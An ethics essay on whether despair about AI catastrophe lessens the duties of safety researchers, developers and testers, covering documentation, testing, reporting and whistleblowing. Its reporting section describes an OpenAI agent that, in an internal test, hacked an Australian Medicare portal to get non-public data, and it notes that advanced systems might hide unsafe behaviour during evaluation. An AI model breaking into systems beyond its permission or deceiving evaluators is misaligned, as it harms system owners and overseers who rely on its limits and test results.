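In the forum post *Fighting without hope*, Akash separates three things that usually go together: believing that a plan will work, feeling good about it, and putting effort into it. In the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol all work equally hard on their plans. Alice thinks hers is 80% likely to work and feels good about it. Bob gives his less than a 10% chance, but he is proud of himself and his colleagues for attempting something so difficult. Carol also gives hers less than a 10% chance, and she feels frustrated and hopeless.

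Bob is pessimistic but not in despair. Carol probably is in despair, but she still acts in hope as Dout and Obst define it. Akash suggests several reasons why she might carry on, including habit, a wish to impress her friends, and having something to protect. Akash also admits to feeling like her sometimes.

*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an early 2023 post by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, is more cheerful. The writer thought that despair was neither useful nor valuable in itself, and listed technical and political reasons to think that a catastrophe was avoidable. A reader asked for a second list, of the truths left out because they didn't encourage hope. The writer replied that a 95% chance of human extinction within their lifetime was credible and awful, but that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. So a person can take a terrible forecast seriously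 and still describe themselves as "feeling pretty optimistic". The writer may feel differently now that AI systems are much more capable.

Some recent posts are gloomier about the prospects but still don't conclude that people should stop. *Have we already lost?* (2026) explains why its writer and others around him have become more pessimistic about their plan, but answers no to the question in its title. One reason it gives is that fast progress has produced concrete examples of danger, which are harder to dismiss than the abstract worries of a few years ago.

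The same outlook can affect two people in opposite ways. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, urged people who thought humanity was very likely doomed to aim at "dying with dignity", by which he meant improving the chances of survival however bad they were. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumes for the sake of argument that his forecast is correct and that improving the chances is the right aim. But it calls the phrase demotivating and depressing, and prefers to concentrate on the ways humanity might still survive. Both attitudes lead to much the same work, so the objection is about what would keep people doing it.

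People who write posts like these are not typical of everyone who has worked on AI. Most are still involved in the field, and several are trying to encourage their readers. A researcher who found the subject unbearable and left is unlikely to have posted about it. The posts therefore can't show how many people in the field despair, or whether carrying on is good for them.

Some people who work on AI expect a catastrophe and still think about it every day. Their example refutes the claim that nobody who expects a catastrophe could be required to think about it, but it doesn't show that Nadia can bear it as well as Bob does.

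### Trying to prevent a catastrophe

The argument from despair relied on the claim that every helpful action requires painful thought, which is false of recycling but closer to the truth about Nadia's work. Someone can set up a monthly donation in an afternoon and then forget about it, but Nadia has to keep thinking about her research. To design a good test, she has to imagine how an AI system might deceive the people who are supposed to control it. She doesn't have to think about extinction all day, though. When a program crashes, for example, she concentrates on finding the bug.

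Nadia's job already makes her face the subject, so one more test adds little to her distress. Her better complaint, like Ruth's at the flood office, is that the whole job is too much. The biggest difference between her and an ordinary citizen who despairs about the climate is that she can resign. She has role duties, meaning duties that come with a position she has taken on, and these normally end when she gives up the position.

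So despair may give Nadia a good reason to resign even if it doesn't cancel any duty she has while she stays. If she keeps the job, her colleagues will assume she is doing it. She can ask for lighter work or a month off, but she mustn't take the salary and quietly stop looking at the results.

Resigning might not release Nadia from all her duties, since she may also have a duty to use her skills. The strength of that duty depends partly on who else could do the work. An island's only doctor ought to give plenty of warning before she retires and help to find a successor, though hardly anyone would say that she has to work until she dies. If the island has forty doctors, one of them can retire whenever she likes. Likewise, if the charity can replace Nadia within a month, the world loses at most a month of her tests.

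Nadia might also find work in the same field that distresses her less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2024 that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. Akash thinks people associate losing hope with giving up, and so wrongly concluded that MIRI had given up. Nadia could make a similar change, but she should first find out what the new job is like, because talking to politicians about the end of the world may be more distressing than debugging software.

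Perhaps Nadia never had a duty to do this work. In bad moments, it helps Akash to remember the difference between duties and honours, and to remember Irena Sendler, who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. We admire Sendler partly because we wouldn't have blamed her for refusing such a terrible risk. Akash also tells readers that they don't have to fight. If Nadia's career is supererogatory, she has no duty to continue it, so she doesn't need to appeal to despair to justify quitting. She may still owe the cause something smaller, such as a letter to her representative or a donation.

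### When the outcome is all or nothing

Dout and Obst could tell a despairing person that there is always some climate harm left to prevent. Even a flood barrier that fails halfway through the night may have saved half the houses. Extinction seems different because humanity either survives or doesn't, so Nadia can't fall back on a smaller success as easily as a climate campaigner can.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Even if extinction is all or nothing, people can make it less likely or delay it. If Nadia's work helped to delay it by a year, eight billion people would have another year to live. AI could also do terrible damage without killing everyone. If one of her tests stops criminals from using a system to shut down hospitals, it has done good whatever a later system does.

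Yudkowsky's answer to the problem is to measure progress differently. As *Don't die with dignity* summarises it, people should maximise the log odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Every doubling of the odds raises the log odds by the same amount, so each doubling counts as equal progress. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to about 67% doubles the odds from 1 to 2, and raising it from one in a million to two in a million almost exactly doubles them too.

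This way of keeping score can encourage a pessimist, since she can make real progress while the probability of survival stays close to zero. But it is a poor guide to how strong her duty is. With eight billion people alive, raising the probability from 50% to 67% would save about 1.3 billion lives in expectation, while raising it from one in a million to two in a million would save 8,000.

One reader of *Fighting without hope* claimed that people make more of a difference by raising the chance of success from 5% to 5.0001% than by raising it from 51% to 51.0001%. The first change does move the log odds about five times as far, but each saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

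If Nadia's share of that benefit were only a thousandth, she would still save eight lives in expectation, so a low chance of success doesn't make her work futile. A more serious worry is that she can't tell whether her work raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a forum post about how much people can be required to do about this danger, mentions the possibility that promoting AI safety has sped up AI development. If Nadia had good evidence that her own work had this effect, she ought to stop because it was dangerous, however she felt about it.

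The all-or-nothing outcome also makes Nadia's job harder to bear. The people who cooked for the Black Panthers' breakfast programme could watch the children eat, but even if humanity survives, Nadia may never know whether her tests had anything to do with it. *Solemn Courage* (2026) describes a related difficulty: everyone may die, and its writer may be unable to do much about it. It maintains that outcomes matter, but says that the motivation to write comes from elsewhere. Someone who can work this way needs less reassurance about results. Nadia might manage it by taking pride in a well-designed test, but she can't make herself feel that pride just because it would be convenient.

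### Building what one fears

If Owen is right about what he is building, his first duty is to stop endangering people. The argument from despair gives him very little excuse not to. The thought that his work might kill everyone is painful, but that is hardly a reason to keep working, because quitting doesn't require him to go on thinking about AI. He needs to have one unpleasant conversation with his manager, and afterwards he can think about the subject as little as he likes.

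Someone who works on AI and expects a catastrophe could object that resigning would mean losing his salary and the career he trained for. However, most people accept that a duty not to harm others can require greater sacrifices than a duty to help them. For example, a man doesn't have to spend his life savings on a stranger's operation, but he mustn't poison a stranger to keep his savings.

It is harder to say what people may do when they impose only a risk. Anyone who drives to the shops slightly endangers pedestrians, and we allow this because the risk is tiny and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Owen's contribution to the danger may be tiny too, but if his work raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. The reasoning that makes Nadia's job worthwhile would then make his very hard to defend. He would have to show that the benefits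 were large enough, for example because the same systems would cure diseases, and that it was fair to risk the lives of people who had never agreed to it.

Avoiding the subject is also worse in Owen's case than in Daniel's. When Daniel refused to think about the floods, he failed to help his neighbours, but he wasn't causing the floods. Owen may be adding to the danger every day he avoids thinking about it. A pharmacist who finds it distressing to read about side effects has to read about them anyway or stop dispensing medicines. Owen likewise has to face the evidence about what he is building or stop building it, and his despair doesn't excuse him from doing one or the other, though it can affect which he chooses.

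The best defence for someone who works on AI and expects a catastrophe is that staying makes the catastrophe less likely. Jacob Coxon attributed this belief to people at Anthropic when he resigned from the company in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

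A utilitarian would give the same reason to George, the chemist in Williams's example. It may be a good reason. If a careless engineer would otherwise do Owen's job, and Owen can persuade the company to delay a dangerous system, he may do more good at the company than outside it. But other companies may speed up to stay ahead of his, and then his work adds to the danger he is trying to reduce. Either way, his defence depends on what other people would do without him, not on how miserable he is.

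Owen should also be suspicious of a belief that lets him keep a large salary. Dout and Obst would suspect moral corruption if he never examined it. He can test the belief by trying to say in advance what would make him leave. If he thinks he is staying to stop his employer from taking reckless risks, he should have some idea of which risks would be too reckless, and tell somebody outside the company who will remind him.

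Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure to win increased. He called for more coordination between AI companies and perhaps a temporary pause in making models more capable.

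Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of this. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to a fuller account in International Business Times, Hubinger meant a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but added that current models did not threaten extinction and that Anthropic was trying its best.

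Two people at the same company expressed much the same alarm in public, though one had just resigned and the other still worked there. In these reports, neither asks to be excused from any duty because the subject is too painful. We can't tell from the reports what they felt. Coxon said of his decision to leave, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." Someone might say this because the work had become unbearable, or because he had decided it was wrong. The second reason would be closer to Williams's point about integrity.

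Coxon's resignation shows that alarm can lead someone to act, but not how often it does, because people who are alarmed and do nothing rarely appear in the news. It also doesn't show that every AI developer who is alarmed ought to resign. An engineer who leaves quietly may achieve very little if the company replaces her the following week. Coxon also spoke publicly, and his post about resigning drew more than 125 million views.

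Someone in Owen's position may owe more than his resignation if he has already helped to create the danger. A soldier who has laid half a minefield can't put things right just by going home, because people may still walk into it. He should at least tell them where the mines are, even though thinking about the minefield will upset him.

### Stakes that seem to have no limit

The size of the catastrophe creates the opposite problem for Nadia. According to *The Tyranny of Existential Risk*, if humanity could have an unimaginably large future, it is hard to justify spending time or money on anything except protecting it. If people can be required to make sacrifices as large as the reasons for them, no amount of misery would seem to release Nadia from her duties. The argument from despair would then be weakest for the people who expect the worst catastrophe, although they may suffer the most from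 thinking about it.

One reply is that people have to look after themselves in order to work well. According to the post, this reply stops working as the time left gets shorter, because people may no longer have years in which to benefit from being well rested. That is only partly right. If Nadia doesn't sleep for three nights, she will probably make more mistakes by the end of the week, so rest can help her work even if the catastrophe is only a month away. But the post is also right that it is bleak to think she is allowed to see her friends only because it makes her more productive.

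Another of the post's examples seems more helpful to Nadia. If reducing the risk overrides everything else, someone might have to torture a huge number of kittens to reduce it by a tiny fraction of a percent. Most people would refuse, so they don't really believe that the stakes override everything. A defender of unlimited duty has a good answer. Torturing kittens wrongs the kittens, whereas Nadia would be making a sacrifice of her own. The example therefore limits what she may do to others without settling how much she must bear herself.

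York's example of the village guard suggests that Nadia may sometimes have to bear a great deal. If she discovers tonight that a system is about to do something catastrophic, she has to stay up and raise the alarm, however wretched it makes her. But this doesn't mean that she must live every day that way. The guard goes home when her watch ends, because other people take their turns. Everybody has a stake in preventing extinction, so Nadia doesn't have to do everyone else's part as well as her own, just as a citizen who shares responsibility for the climate doesn't.

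People who feel how high the stakes are can also mistake distress for work. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* describes an impulse to keep existential risk in mind at all times, as if refusing to live a normal life were a way of fighting it, and states plainly that it isn't. Being afraid at dinner doesn't improve anyone's work. So even if Nadia has a very demanding duty to reduce the risk, she has no duty to dread it, and she fails nobody by forgetting about it for an evening.

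### When the work makes someone ill

If Nadia has been depressed for months and her doctor thinks the job is keeping her ill, she should leave. She doesn't need to prove first that someone else can do the work as well, or that her contribution was small. The charity can cover for her as it would if she had broken her back.

If she stays, her illness may get worse while billions of people gain very little from tests she is too unwell to design. She may find this hard to accept, because she can always tell herself, misleadingly, that billions of lives matter more than her health. Someone else should help her decide, preferably a doctor or a friend who doesn't work in the field.

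Her colleagues may not notice how ill she is. People in most offices would be alarmed if somebody said that everyone was going to die soon, but her colleagues might agree and discuss when it will happen. She could be dangerously depressed even if her forecast is reasonable, so they should ask whether she is eating and sleeping, and get her urgent help if she talks about harming herself.

They should also make it easy for her to leave. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* says people in the field ought to support those who step back from the problem while they work out what else they could or should do. For Nadia, that might mean her friends still invite her to dinner and don't ask when she is coming back.

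## Whether documentation, reporting and testing are still owed

Someone who can't bear a career in AI may be free to leave it, but while she stays she faces much smaller demands, such as recording a test result or reporting a fault. The argument that despair reduces her duties is weakest for these safety measures, because they usually take little time or money and most of them protect people whether or not a catastrophe comes.

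*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver to pick up weather reports. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost for want of it. The court probably would not have excused a captain who went without a receiver because weather reports made him despair.

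Kierans and colleagues think that companies developing the most advanced AI have a similar duty to document their safety measures, their tests and any unexpected abilities they discover. They don't count how often companies do this, and they argue that outsiders can't tell because the companies disclose so little. They also argue that competition rewards companies for racing ahead at the expense of safety. They concede that strict documentation rules may have added time and cost in aviation, so a complete safety record for a large AI system takes time and money. But it often takes one engineer little time to write down what she tested, what she expected and what happened.

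### Writing things down

Most public documentation of AI models takes the form of a model card, a page that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Someone who has just trained a small model could probably write a useful one in an afternoon. She would have to remember which data she used and which languages the model handles poorly, but she could write the card without considering the risk of extinction.

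Few model cards contain much about risk. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues analysed 461,181 model cards for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, all of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, limitations or something similar. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged, and others only referred the reader to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about one in fifty of those analysed, had any real information about risk.

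Developers had also copied most of the risk sections word for word from other cards. Two years earlier, 17% of cards had such a section. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because many new models are adaptations of older ones, and people reuse the older descriptions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) similarly found that an adapted model's card was, on average, about half as long as the card of the model it came from. Popular models may have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

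Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, and surveyed 86, about how they deal with possible failures. Between 24% and 34% of those surveyed gave documentation a low priority, depending on the kind of failure it concerned. When asked what made AI failures in general hard to deal with, more than 80% agreed that they had too few staff, 79% that policies were vague or missing, and 74% that they lacked time or money. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that organisations often give nobody an incentive to write documentation.

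None of the obstacles in the survey concerns distress. However, the survey covered only obstacles that had come up in the interviews, and most participants worked on ordinary software, so few of them may have been expecting a catastrophe. Despair may still stop some people from keeping records, but the results suggest that many people skip the work for other reasons. A despairing developer might therefore ask herself whether she wrote model cards before she began to despair.

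Documentation first benefits the people who build on the model. Participants in the survey rated poor documentation and staff shortages as their two worst problems, tied with each other. Suppose a company wants to use a speech model in a telephone service for farmers. If the developers report in the model card that it mishears rural accents, the company can choose another model or collect more recordings. That information is useful this year even if AI kills everyone in ten years, and it stays useful for longer if AI doesn't.

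A written record can also help when a colleague avoids thinking about a result. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the way the Japanese nuclear industry was run before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. An engineer who can't stand to think about an alarming result has a motive to overlook it too. If she takes five minutes to record it, somebody else can examine it.

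A template makes this easier, because she only has to answer its questions. But a template can also make a missing record look finished, as tens of thousands of cards on Hugging Face contained a template nobody had filled in. Vague questions lead to vague answers, such as "makes mistakes", one of the risks Rao and colleagues found on the cards. They suggest that a risk description should at least specify the situation in which the harm might occur. "In which language did the model do worst?" is a better question than "What are the risks?" and is no more upsetting to answer.

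*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is about using a language model to write model cards. A developer who dreads the task could use such a tool and check the draft, but the tool can't supply results for tests that nobody ran.

### A two-hour test

Most of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed said they tested for failures, but some only asked the model a few random questions and looked at the answers. In the survey, 16% gave testing a low priority when they were worried about how the model would behave, and 27% when they were worried about misuse. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that about 74% of the models in a sample inspected by hand had cards with no information about evaluation. Some developers may have tested their models without recording it, but unrecorded tests do little to help people choose a model.

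Testing matters even apart from the risk of extinction. Gao and colleagues also classified 874 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI, and half were reliability failures, such as a self-driving car running a red light.

An invented example, with invented figures, shows how much of a test's value remains under a pessimistic forecast. Helen is an engineer at a company whose AI system manages appointments for clinics. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and she is in despair. Before each release, she is supposed to spend two hours testing whether the system does things it has no permission to do. Whoever designed the test was worried about AI escaping human control, but the test also catches ordinary faults, such as cancelling the wrong patient's appointment.

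Suppose there is a one in fifty chance that this version has a fault only Helen's test would catch. If the company missed it, 10,000 patients would each lose half an hour over the following year, or 5,000 hours in all. The test would therefore save an expected 100 hours of patients' time. To be as generous as possible to Helen, assume that the test does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

Her pessimism makes little difference if the 80% risk is spread evenly over the ten years. There is then an 8% chance that everyone dies in the first year, and even if that wiped out the whole year's benefit, the test would still save 92 hours in expectation. If the catastrophe would come tomorrow or not at all, the expected saving would fall to 20 hours. That is much smaller but still positive, as is the value of reducing the risk of extinction.

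Helen's added distress outweighs the test only if it exceeds the test's benefit minus her two hours of work. The table shows how much distress that would take if an hour of it is as bad as an hour of a patient's lost time, and if it is three times as bad.

| Helen's forecast | Patients' time saved | Distress needed, if equally bad | Distress needed, if three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 100 hours | 98 hours | about 33 hours |
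| 80% risk, spread over ten years | 92 hours | 90 hours | 30 hours |
| 80% risk, all of it tomorrow | 20 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours |

On Helen's actual forecast, the test would have to cause at least 30 hours of extra misery. Daniel, who had managed not to think about the floods, ruminated for three hours after checking the river gauge. Helen already thinks about AI every day, so checking whether a booking system cancels the wrong appointments would probably add much less.

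She could reply that people may give their own suffering more weight than a stranger's. If she counts her own time and distress ten times over, her two hours of work count as 20, and adding a little over seven hours of distress would outweigh the 92. In the last row of the table, the work alone would cancel out the benefit, even if she felt no distress. But the company already pays her for those two hours, so they are hardly a sacrifice. And if she would be wretched for a whole day after each test, she can message a colleague to ask them to run it.

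The test might not be worth running if the fault would inconvenience only 50 patients, because the expected saving would be half an hour, less than the test takes. Nobody would then have a duty to run it for the patients' sake, not even an engineer who enjoyed testing and expected humanity to flourish.

### Tests that require the painful thought

Some tests are much harder on the tester than others. In red-teaming, people attack an AI system to find out what harm it can do. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) explains that a good red-teamer needs "an antagonistic imagination", and that red-teamers succeed by uncovering and reviewing increasingly harmful material. Nadia, who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also has to imagine the danger to do her job.

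The results may not console her either. If the system fails the test, her fears look more justified, and she may not be able to trust a pass. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that an advanced system might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so a pass could itself be a sign of deception.

The psychological harm that red-teaming can do to testers is the strongest case for exemption. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls red-teamers' unmet mental health needs a critical workplace safety concern. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* acknowledges that there is little empirical research on how the work affects people, and relies largely on what is known about content moderators and others who see disturbing material. Distress from seeing such material is also different from despair about the future, and a tester can have either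 without the other.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* looks for safeguards in the practices of actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators. Sharing the work may be the most useful safeguard for a tester in despair. One person can design the attacks while another reads the results, and they can swap or hand over to colleagues after a month. A nurse who regularly breaks bad news to families wouldn't be shirking if she asked for a week on another ward. The team still has to test the system, but each member does less of the testing.

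A team that hands its tests to someone else for the sake of its members' health might also get more reliable results, because a second tester may notice what the first one missed. In Navaie's pilot study of ten AI safety papers, nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample was very small, so the true figure could well be above zero.

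Sharing the work doesn't always help. A company with only one tester can't rotate the job, and staff shortages were among the most common complaints in the survey by Gao and colleagues. If everybody on the team is in despair, rotation only moves the distress from one person to another. It may also increase the total, since someone who has been avoiding the subject can find it more distressing than someone who faces it every day. Volunteers and people paid by the task may get no support beyond what the organisers choose to give them.

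When nobody can share the work, a tester who would suffer badly by continuing may have no duty to do so, but the company still has a duty to get the testing done. If a building firm's only inspector has developed a fear of heights, the firm has to find another inspector or delay the opening rather than let people move in under an unchecked roof. The tester should make sure her managers know she hasn't done the test, because otherwise they may assume it was passed.

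### Reporting and the Medicare breach

Reporting a fault usually takes less time than finding it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, was researching Australian spending on medicine in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

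OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs by its agents. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after the record and 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". None of the accounts suggests that despair contributed to the delay.

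The breach seems to have done little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Reporting the breach still mattered, because OpenAI's email explained that its agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Until Services Australia knew this, it could hardly fix the weakness, and a criminal might have found the same way in. After learning of the breach, the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

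None of this benefit depends on whether humanity survives the century. To report the breach, an employee who had discovered it and despaired about AI would only have needed to think about a server in Australia for as long as it took to write a paragraph. The incident might have upset her, since an AI system had got around the restrictions meant to stop it. But she would probably have been upset as soon as she discovered it, so only the added distress of writing the paragraph would count against her duty to report.

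OpenAI had some reason to investigate first, because false alarms waste people's time. But it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, since a warning can be useful before the cause is known.

She would also make sure that somebody had read her report. OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security problems, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. A person who emails a report of a serious fault and hears nothing for a week has not done enough. She should phone someone, or ask a colleague to do it if she finds the subject unbearable.

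### When a report can cost someone her job

An employee may have a much better reason than despair to keep quiet. Suppose Helen runs her test and finds that the booking system sometimes sends one patient's medical notes to another. Her manager tells her to forget about it, and she has reason to think the company will sack her if she goes to the regulator. She has rent to pay, and perhaps no other company would hire her afterwards.

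The risk to Helen's salary raises an ordinary demandingness objection. A cheerful engineer in the same position would face the same risk, so Helen's despair adds nothing to this part of her case. She can separate the risk from the despair by asking whether she would report the fault if nobody could sack her, and whether she would report it if doing so didn't upset her. If she needs only protection from dismissal, the argument from despair is irrelevant.

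The risk of dismissal could release her from some duties to report. She probably doesn't have to give up her career over a spelling mistake on a model card, but protecting many patients' private notes might be worth a considerable risk. Short of going to the regulator, she can put her warning to her manager in writing, tell whoever is responsible for patients' privacy, or refuse to sign a form that says the system passed. Even if she has no duty to go to the regulator, she mustn't sign the form, because she would then be helping to deceive the clinics.

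Helen's pessimism also weakens her objection. If she discounts the good her report would do because everyone may soon be dead, she has to discount her future salary for the same reason. On her forecast, there is only a 36% chance that anyone will be alive after eight years. This discount barely applies to next month's rent, so she is entitled to worry about that.

A protected channel would let Helen report the fault without her manager finding out, or would forbid the company to punish her for it. This deals with retaliation better than with despair, since a secure job doesn't make the subject any less painful. A sympathetic colleague could spare her that pain by filing the report for her, but the company may then sack the colleague instead.

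Protected channels also fail in predictable ways. If only Helen and one other person saw the result, leaving her name off the report does little to hide her identity. A law against dismissal may eventually bring her compensation, but it can't stop her colleagues from shunning her in the meantime. And a channel is useless if nobody reads the reports. When fear of losing her job does release an engineer from her duty to report, the people who threatened her are to blame for the silence, and they still have to tell the patients.

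### What the law requires

Some of these precautions are now legal duties, mostly for companies rather than their employees. According to Kierans and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to document how they evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to give the EU's AI Office access to their records on request. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

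California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required companies to assess their systems for catastrophic risks, but signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

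A legal duty gives people an extra moral reason to keep records and report faults, because regulators and the public come to rely on them. A regulator is also unlikely to excuse a company's missed deadline because its staff had despaired. But the law doesn't settle what anyone morally owes. It can require a form that helps nobody, and a severely depressed employee may do nothing wrong by leaving such a form unfinished. It can also leave out important duties. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts may treat even voluntary safety standards as evidence of what is reasonable, but many developers will never be taken to court. If one of them lives in a country with no AI law and learns that her speech model makes errors in the doses doctors dictate, she still ought to warn the clinic that uses it.
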